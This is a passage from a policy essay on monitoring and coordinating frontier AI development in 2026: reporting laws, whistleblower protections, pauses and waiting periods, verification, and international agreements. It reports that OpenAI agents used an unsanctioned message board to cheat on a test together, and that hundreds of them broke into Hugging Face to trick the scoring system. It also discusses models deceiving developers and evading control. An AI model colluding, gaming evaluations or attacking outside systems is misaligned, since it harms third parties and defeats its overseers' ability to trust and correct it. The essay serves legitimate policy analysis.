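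Computing power also determines which models the two state laws cover. Both apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Developers calculate this total themselves, so outside estimates can help find companies that should be reporting but aren't. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027 and consider, among other things, whether outsiders can check who is covered.

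### Tests before release

Companies run most tests in-house, although government institutes and outside evaluators sometimes take part. Under SB 53, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk by the day it releases a new frontier model. Companies that sign the European code carry out a full risk assessment before release and send the EU's AI Office a report by the release date. The report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can judge the results for themselves. If the AI Office thinks a company is acting in good faith, it can accept a shorter interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the rest.

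Regulators may therefore receive the report on the same day customers receive the model. These reports are most useful on the many-team path, where each one also gives some warning about similar models that rivals will soon release. The European code also calls for lighter tests during development, at points the company chooses, but the company learns the results first.

A leader that stops releasing models avoids most of this. Both state laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so internal use does not trigger a public report. In *AI 2027*, a similar definition leaves the British government unaware of OpenBrain's new models.

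### Reports on internal use

SB 53 partly closes this gap. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The New York State Senate's version is slightly stricter, because the regulator must agree to any other schedule.

Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model might do so by helping someone make a biological weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful supervision, or by evading its developer's control. Neither law requires the summary to state how capable the model is or how far ahead it is of the company's public models. A company whose internal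 model is nine months ahead of its public ones could truthfully report that the risk is low without mentioning the gap.

An event at a random point in a quarter happens, on average, about six weeks before the next summary. If research is running at ten times its normal pace, the company makes 15 months of ordinary progress in that time. The summaries are also confidential. New York's regulator may share them with other government bodies, but the equivalent provision in California's SB 53 covers only incident reports and reports from employees. A federal agency trying to compare companies might therefore have to ask New York for summaries that California already has.

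Several possible leaders would not have to send summaries. A laboratory with rich investors and no products could train the world's best model and still fall below the revenue threshold. Neither law counts lawful activity by the federal government as a catastrophic risk, and SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A secret government programme like the one in the *Arms race* scenario would probably fall outside both laws.

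Companies that sign the European code have to look further ahead and estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk category than any they have built so far. Their reports also describe how they plan to develop a model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI systems, and how more advanced models may differ from it. For their most capable released models, they usually update the report at least every six months. The AI Office could therefore hear about a more powerful model before its release. But the reports cover models on the European market, so a company that sold nothing there would not have to send one.

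### How much of the research AI does

The pace of automated research may matter more than the ability of any one model, because it can widen a lead. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), which followed a two-day workshop with 20 participants from several countries, proposes ways to track that pace and describes two thresholds.

A company crosses the first threshold when AI agents do most of its internal research and engineering. A laboratory with 1,000 engineers and researchers, for example, has crossed it if giving up its AI agents would set it back more than laying off 500 of those people. No company is likely to test this directly, so Clymer and colleagues suggest watching how much code the agents write on their own, whether they can do tasks that take researchers weeks, and how helpful technical staff find them.

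The second threshold is more dangerous. AI agents cross it when they can quickly improve themselves or other systems to catastrophic capabilities, for example within a year, with only a handful of people and less than 100 times the computing power of a frontier training run. Developers could watch for this by measuring the pace of algorithmic progress, running controlled trials of how much AI speeds up their staff, and tracking scores on tests of dangerous abilities. Clymer and colleagues did not set a numerical trigger because they thought it hard to predict whether rapid improvement would continue or level off.

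They also observed that the American and British institutes had no way to assess models that companies used only internally. They wanted developers to tell their home governments quickly about catastrophic risks from such models, and suggested that officials could interview or survey technical staff. SB 53 became law later that year, but its summaries go to a state emergency office and need not include any of these figures. New York's regulator can add reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency, so it might be able to ask for the figures without a new law.

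Some companies have published parts of this evidence, such as Anthropic's comparison of its models with human researchers and OpenAI's figures on internal AI coding. Figures measured the same way every quarter at every leading company would be much more useful. A rise at only one company might mean that its lead is about to grow, while a rise at all of them would suggest a faster race between many teams. These figures would not reveal a new idea that a few people found without much help from AI.

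### Incident reports

Rules on incidents are more specific, with deadlines that range from one day to 15.

| Rule | What happened | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| California | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery |
| New York, from 2027 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it occurred |
| Both states | An incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
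| European code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| European code | A serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft or escape of a model's weights | 5 days |
| European code | A death | 10 days |
| European code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The European deadlines run from when the company learns that its model was involved, so a slow investigation delays the report. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* records that the Commission issued a standard form in November 2025. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* cites the difference between state deadlines of 72 hours and 15 days as an example of the patchwork of rules that the Trump administration wants to replace.

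The definitions of a reportable incident matter more than the reporting deadlines. In both states, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. The theft of Agent-2 in *AI 2027*, which keeps a Chinese rival in the race, would therefore not count when it happened, although the European code would require a report within five days. An attack like the one on Hugging Face that hurt nobody and did less than $1 billion in damage would count in California only if the model had deceived its developer to get round the developer's controls. The deception would also have to happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

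Near misses are often the most useful warnings because nobody has been hurt yet. The European code asks companies to include patterns in their near-miss data when they report a serious incident, and to update their risk reports if a near miss undermines the case that the model is safe. The state laws impose no general duty to report near misses.

The public learns much less than regulators do. Incident reports are exempt from both states' public records laws, and the states publish only anonymised summaries once a year. The California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first summary as due on 1 January 2027, and New York's is due a year later. If a company discovered an incident on 2 January 2027, California regulators would know by 17 January, but the public might have to wait until 2028 for a version without the company's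 name. Until then, a serious incident could not serve as a public warning unless someone leaked it.

### Outside evaluators and federal proposals

An independent evaluator with access to several companies' internal models could measure how far ahead the leader really is, which no other instrument does directly. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, which covered unreleased models, showed the value of such access.

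Under the European code, companies should use independent evaluators, meaning evaluators with no financial or management ties to the company, unless they can justify an exception. SB 53 requires much less. Large developers must describe their approach to outside assessment and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in testing a new model, but they don't have to involve any. Evaluators may also have to rely on the company to tell them which models exist.

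A bipartisan House draft published in June 2026 by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have strengthened the rules by requiring audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. It would also have written existing federal programmes into law, according to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

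A House bill followed in July and could become the first comprehensive federal framework for frontier AI, according to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026). A Senate draft in September would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). It would also have overridden state AI laws.

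None of these had become law by early December. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterm elections, but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard. The effect on monitoring would depend largely on what replaced the state rules. Audits twice a year are less frequent than quarterly summaries, but an auditor who can inspect the evidence may learn far more than an official reading the company's own summary. If a federal law overrode the state laws and did not cover internal use, regulators would lose one of their few regular sources of information about unreleased models.

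### Whistleblowers and the OpenAI dismissals

Evaluators and regulators often need someone inside the company to tell them what to ask about. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

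The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

These accounts do not settle who was right. A company has good reasons to protect sensitive information, and an evaluator may need some of that information to do its work. But even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators, so hearing less from OpenAI's staff should not reassure outsiders. The dismissals did not silence everyone, since Mills still found many sources for the account published six weeks later.

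SB 53 protects some disclosures of this kind. Developers may not retaliate against employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. If such an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns.

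However, these protections apply only to reports made to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company, not to outside evaluators or journalists. A researcher could therefore be safer taking a concern to the attorney general than discussing it with METR. Other employees, such as engineers with no safety role, have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. A report that a company is a year ahead of its rivals would not usually qualify, because a lead alone is neither a specific danger nor a violation.

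Protection is weaker elsewhere. The RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers. The European code lists not retaliating against employees as one possible sign of a healthy risk culture. This applies only when employees publish information or give it to the authorities, and have reasonable grounds to believe it is true.

### A breakthrough that needs little computing power

Most of these instruments would miss the kind of breakthrough Byrnes expects. His guess implies a training run of fewer than 2 × 10²² operations, less than 1/5,000 of the threshold in the state laws. The developer would have no large building site, perhaps no product or revenue, and only a few employees who could speak out.

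Even a discovery inside a large company could fall outside the reporting rules. OpenAI and Anthropic must report on internal use of their frontier models, but a powerful model trained with so little computing power would not legally count as a frontier model. SB 53's whistleblower provisions also cover dangers from any other general-purpose model trained on broad data, provided the company has also trained a frontier model. An employee might therefore be protected when reporting a danger that the company had no duty to report.

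The California Legislature acknowledged part of this problem in the law's findings, warning that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and require new legislation. But lowering the threshold far enough would be difficult, because Byrnes estimates that tens of thousands of groups could train such a system and that nearly all of them would be doing something harmless.

The European code comes closest to requiring the right information. Companies that sign it must tell the AI Office about changes that affect the risks from AI, such as a new architecture that greatly improves efficiency. But they do this in the report on a released model, and a small group with an unimpressive prototype would have no such report to write. The indicators from Clymer and colleagues would not help much either, because their definition of "little compute" allows almost 100 times the compute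 of a frontier training run. Even if the frontier were still at GPT-4's level, that would be about 100,000 times Byrnes's upper figure.

The older idea of monitoring public research is better suited to this case, as long as the researchers are still publishing. Officials could follow unusual approaches to AI and test them for exceptionally efficient learning. They would have to test often. If a method showed promise only in the three months before it became dangerous, a yearly test would have a one-in-four chance of falling within that period. Monthly tests would leave at least two months to act, provided officials were already watching the right group and the group let them test its latest version.

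## Coordination: from a warning sign to joint action

Two months of warning are useful only if somebody acts during them. Companies and governments may all see the same worrying test result and still wait for someone else to act first.

### Why evidence alone may not move people

Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that AI would never have a fire alarm. He relied on a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire while smoke drifted into the room. Of the students who were alone, 75 per cent reacted. When a student sat with two actors who pretended not to care, only 10 per cent did. Five of the eight groups of three ordinary students did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough.

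If the three students in each group had decided independently, at least one would have reacted about 98 per cent of the time (1 − 0.25³). The usual explanation for the much lower figure is that each student tried to look calm while checking how the others were reacting, and saw that they looked calm too.

A fire alarm gets people out of this trap. Yudkowsky pointed out that an alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke from under a door, yet people leave when they hear one because everyone knows the others heard it too, and nobody looks foolish for leaving. He expected AI to produce many warning signs, but thought people would always be able to argue about what they meant. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, people learned partly that AI had improved and partly that chess was easier for computers than they had thought.

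He did not expect experts to settle such arguments. Even the people leading a project can misjudge how close it is to success, and people outside it usually know less. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw the first one.

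Yudkowsky also suggested a test for people who feel too uncertain to act. They imagine that everyone else shares their estimate of when AGI will arrive and agrees on what people should do at that point. If acting now feels much easier, their hesitation has more to do with other people than with the evidence.

Grace replied in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021) that this account overstates how special fire alarms are. An alarm is evidence of a fire, and it also gives people an excuse to leave without admitting that they are afraid. Other events can partly serve the same purposes, so a group can gradually become more able to act without a single signal that prompts everyone. The experiment is also an imperfect comparison, because the students had a few minutes among strangers, while people have had years to discuss AI and hear respected colleagues say that they are worried.

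Practice also matters. Fire drills teach schoolchildren in advance which signal to respond to and what to do. The contingency plans that Sarma and colleagues recommend could do the same for governments.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The events of 2026 are a reasonable test of the two views. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation by two safety groups, METR and Redwood Research. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scoring system. The agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

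Outsiders could hardly have predicted the attack, because most of the activity came from an internal model and only about 5 per cent came from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. So there was a sign inside the company about two months before the attack, which might have been enough time to prevent it if someone had noticed and understood the sign.

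OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and the investigators took no payment. But the agreement covered only how the agents behaved and why, not whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the breach went or whether the planned fixes would be enough. The public therefore got a good account of what the agents did, but no independent assessment of whether it could happen again. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the causes of the worst ones. The Decoder also reported that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

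Anthropic responded by temporarily changing its own pace of development. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune in early September that this was a good first step, but that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier." He also said that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

Later that month, Anthropic's chief executive went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing the improvement of AI (Amodei, 2026). His two reasons were the break-in and how much AI had begun to speed up its own development. He worried that a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, and said that every leading company should act as if the incident had happened to it.

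Governments did less. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September, China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, with the next round due in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Days later, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." By 2 October, Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according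 to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*Los Angeles Times*, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). A lawsuit could eventually establish what a careful company should have done, but it is a slow way to respond to an attack that might recur within months.

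Grace's view fits the public mood of 2026 better than Yudkowsky's does. The head of a leading company openly called for slower progress. As of July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down. Embarrassment apparently did not stop them from saying so. Yudkowsky better predicted what happened next, because people still disagreed about what the break-in meant. Amodei observed that it was easy to dismiss, since nobody was hurt, the economic damage was minimal, and it could be seen as one company's failure. It is also unclear how much of the diplomacy was a reaction to the break-in.

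### What a six-week delay buys

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and was not reacting to any incident. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

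The AI Futures Project modeled the delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about a twentieth of the six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the estimate is slightly too low. The figure is so small because Anthropic is delaying only a training run. Its staff and AI agents can keep looking for better methods, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they find.

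Amodei also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly better model to improve future models. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. The AI Futures Project's model suggests that such a waiting period would gain much more time than the training delay.

| Measure | Full automation of AI research comes later by | Automation of nearly all white-collar work comes later by |
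|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very wide ranges, and they assume the wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress. The figures for the longer wait also assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model, which Lifland calls generous. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The two analyses agree, but they are not independent evidence because they share a model.

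The total delay can be longer than a single wait because each new model has to wait in turn. It is still only a few months, because research continues with the best model already in use, which is nearly as good as the one waiting. Amodei had argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not provide that much time.

### Why the closest rival sets the limit

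These estimates would be disappointing even if Anthropic had no competitors. With close competitors there is a further limit, since a pause by one company does not stop the others:

*delay in the first arrival = the pause or the lead over the next team, whichever is shorter*

The median lead among released models since September 2024 has been 56 days. If a company with that lead stopped all its work for six weeks, advanced AI would arrive six weeks later, and the company would still be two weeks ahead. If it stopped for six months, its rival would get there first, and the pause would delay advanced AI by only 56 days. If the two companies were level, or if the company that paused was already behind, the pause would not delay advanced AI at all.

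| Who pauses | Closest team that keeps working | Most time the pause can gain |
|---|---|---|
| One leading American company | Another American company | About 2 months |
| All the leading American companies | A Chinese company | Roughly 4 to 12 months |
| The leading companies in both countries | A secret project, or a company elsewhere | Depends on how well each country can check |

The range in the middle row combines Epoch AI's measurements with Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Unreleased models could make any of these leads longer or shorter. The calculation also assumes that rivals keep their current plans, but Amodei is counting on them to change them.

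In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls his theory a "Race to the Top". When someone takes a job at Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says the other companies become much more interested in the practice after a few people do this. A little evidence from 2026 supports this. The White House accord advocated steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators, and in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) includes OpenAI among the companies that want to pace development. If other companies copied a delay, it would be worth far more than two or three days.

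Anthropic's delay may also be worth more than the estimate suggests if the company uses it well. Better security, for example, could stop a rival from stealing the weights of its next model. A theft could quickly erase months of the company's lead, along with the time that a later pause could gain.

Persuading every American company to slow down may take a change in the law. Amodei writes that some useful kinds of coordination are legally challenging and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rival companies.

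### Checking that others have slowed down

A company that agrees to slow down will want to know that its competitors have done the same. In June 2026, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI and said that the leading laboratories would have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed down. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that Anthropic loosely modeled the idea on the arms-control agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that Anthropic wanted to slow down at all. A good verification system would make that question less important, because nobody would have to judge a company's sincerity.

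Limits on missiles are much easier to check than limits on AI. American and Soviet inspectors could count missiles and watch the gates of the factories that made them. But a forbidden training run uses the same chips as a permitted one, so inspectors would have to find out what the chips were doing.

Inspectors could examine a random sample of chips rather than every one. If 1,000 of a data centre's 100,000 chips are being used for a forbidden project, inspectors who examine 300 chips at random have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 1,000, provided they can recognise forbidden work. If the project uses only ten chips, their chance drops to 3 per cent. Checking a small random sample could therefore catch a large project, but would nearly always miss the sort of project Byrnes expects. It would also miss chips that nobody had declared, so inspectors would also need records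 of who had made and bought chips.

The measures that gain the most time seem to be the hardest to check. A delay to a big training run would be fairly easy to confirm, because thousands of chips would be idle or doing something else. The waiting period gains far more time, but confirming that a company is keeping to it requires knowing which model its researchers and agents use every day. Satellite images can't show this. An evaluator inside the company with access to its records could probably find out, although staff might still hide a model.

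Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. They can confirm that one company has kept its promises, but an agreement will hold only if each company also trusts the evaluators at the others.

### What each path demands

On the breakthrough path, there may be no time to negotiate. If Byrnes is right, a system could go from unimpressive to superintelligent in a single training run. Governments and laboratories would have to agree beforehand on which result should trigger action, whom the discoverers should tell, and what happens next. A modest agreement might be that any group whose system learns new skills with a tiny fraction of the usual computing power tells a named authority and waits two weeks before making the system bigger. A false alarm would delay work by only two weeks, so people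 could respond even to weak signs. Getting the right people to agree is much harder, because thousands of small groups might be working on unusual methods, and the one that succeeds may never have heard of the agreement.

A single leading team is easier to find and has more room to slow down. A team that is a year ahead could stop for six months and still be first. But it may have little reason to accept limits, since no competitor can match what it has. Outsiders therefore need access to check its internal models and how it uses them, and they need to secure that access early, while the company still depends on customers, investors and permits. Anthropic offered such access voluntarily, but a company can withdraw a voluntary offer. The law Amodei proposes would require every frontier company to have embedded evaluators, and would let the government block the training or internal use of a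 model that poses an unacceptable risk.

With many teams, the checks have to be mutual. The kind of information the teams share also matters, because in the race model closely matched teams took more risk when they knew each other's strength. An evaluator could reduce this problem by reporting only whether a company had kept to the agreed pace, not how good its best model was. Competitors would then know that they could be careful without falling behind, but they wouldn't know how little it would take to get ahead.

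### One Western project

Governments could merge several Western companies instead of getting them to trust one another. In *Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (2024), written for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson examined how this would affect racing, security and the concentration of power.

Merging the companies would end the race between them. It would also pool their chips, which could lengthen the West's lead over China and leave more time for safety. But China might see a huge government-backed project as a threat and speed up its own work. The effect on security is also uncertain. A state could protect one project better than companies protect several, but the project would hold everyone's secrets in one place and attract more determined spies.

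The main objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power. Several companies limit one another, because customers, staff and governments can turn to a competitor if one of them behaves badly. A single project would have no domestic competitor, and the few people who controlled it might be able to use its AI against everyone else. Hadshar and Davidson lean against merging for this reason. Supporters can reply that competition may not last, since automated research could put one company far ahead of the others. In that case, a planned project with checks by courts, legislators and evaluators built in might be safer than a company that became dominant by accident. The strength of this reply depends on whether those checks would still work once the project had much better AI than the people checking it.

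### Threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose a form of restraint that needs much less trust. They argue that no great power would stand by while a rival built an AI that could dominate it. A state that saw this coming could spy on the project, covertly interfere with its training runs, launch cyberattacks on its power supply, or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Each state would know this, so none would bid for dominance. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To keep it stable, they suggest that states make clear what they would do at each stage, build data centres far from cities, and accept some inspection.

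A state can only deter what it can detect, and the moment when an AI project becomes a threat to other states is harder to recognize than a nuclear launch. Ho and colleagues found that statistical signs of an acceleration are often false alarms, so a government that ordered an attack because of one could start a war over a threat that didn't exist. If it waited for better evidence, it might act too late. In RAND's simulations, even strong and early attempts to hold back a leader usually failed once AI was speeding up its own research.

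The threat works best against a very large project in known buildings. It would hardly work against a method that runs on ten chips, and on the many-team path it is unclear which of several companies a rival state should attack. It could still be useful in the background, because a government that fears sabotage has a reason to let foreign inspectors in and prove that its data centres are not being used for anything alarming.

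### Transparency between the United States and China

*AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, describes the agreement its forecasters would prefer, in which the United States and China slow down together and each lets the other see enough of its AI development to be confident it is complying. Lifland explains that they think a domestic slowdown is not enough because learning to build superintelligence safely would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. So they want the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate.

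Amodei disagrees. He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and that people can build it safely. Lifland reads him as believing that a slowdown within the United States could make the risk very small. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how long the safety work will take. The American lead might be just long enough for a year of work, but if the work takes ten years, no country can do it alone without falling far behind.

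The best objection to the plan is that either country might cheat. Openness about known data centres would not reveal a hidden one, and a small secret project becomes more dangerous as algorithms improve, because it needs fewer chips to reach the same level. A country that had honestly stopped could then lose its lead without knowing it. If China is determined to race whatever happens, the AI Futures Project's fallback is for the United States to resume development, but as slowly as it can without losing, and to try to slow China down too.

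The two governments are far from any of this. The incident channel they agreed on in September would let each tell the other about an accident, but not inspect anything. If an AI agent attacked Chinese computers, a quick call could still help persuade Beijing that the attack was not deliberate. Regular contact may also make a larger agreement easier to reach later, though Trump's rejection of calls for more cooperation suggests that such an agreement will not come soon.

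### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain is seeking agreement among a wider group of countries. On 30 November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. The British Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a Manchester Compact covering human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

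The G20 includes both the United States and China, so the Compact could at least give them common definitions. If all its members agreed on what counts as a serious incident and how quickly to report one, the next break-in might work more like a real fire alarm, because governments would have said in advance that it mattered. The commitment to independent checks could also make it easier for countries to ask for embedded evaluators.

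But a country can easily sign a principle and then interpret it to suit itself. Almost any government could claim that humans control its AI, and nothing announced so far would let other countries check. According to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026), Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill.

The timing may be a bigger problem. G20 leaders usually meet towards the end of the year, so the Compact might not exist until late 2027. Amodei estimates that a far more dangerous group of agents is 6 to 12 months away, which, counted from September 2026, means between March and September 2027. If he is even roughly right, countries would need to agree on the Compact's most urgent parts, such as telling one another about serious incidents, well before leaders sign the rest.
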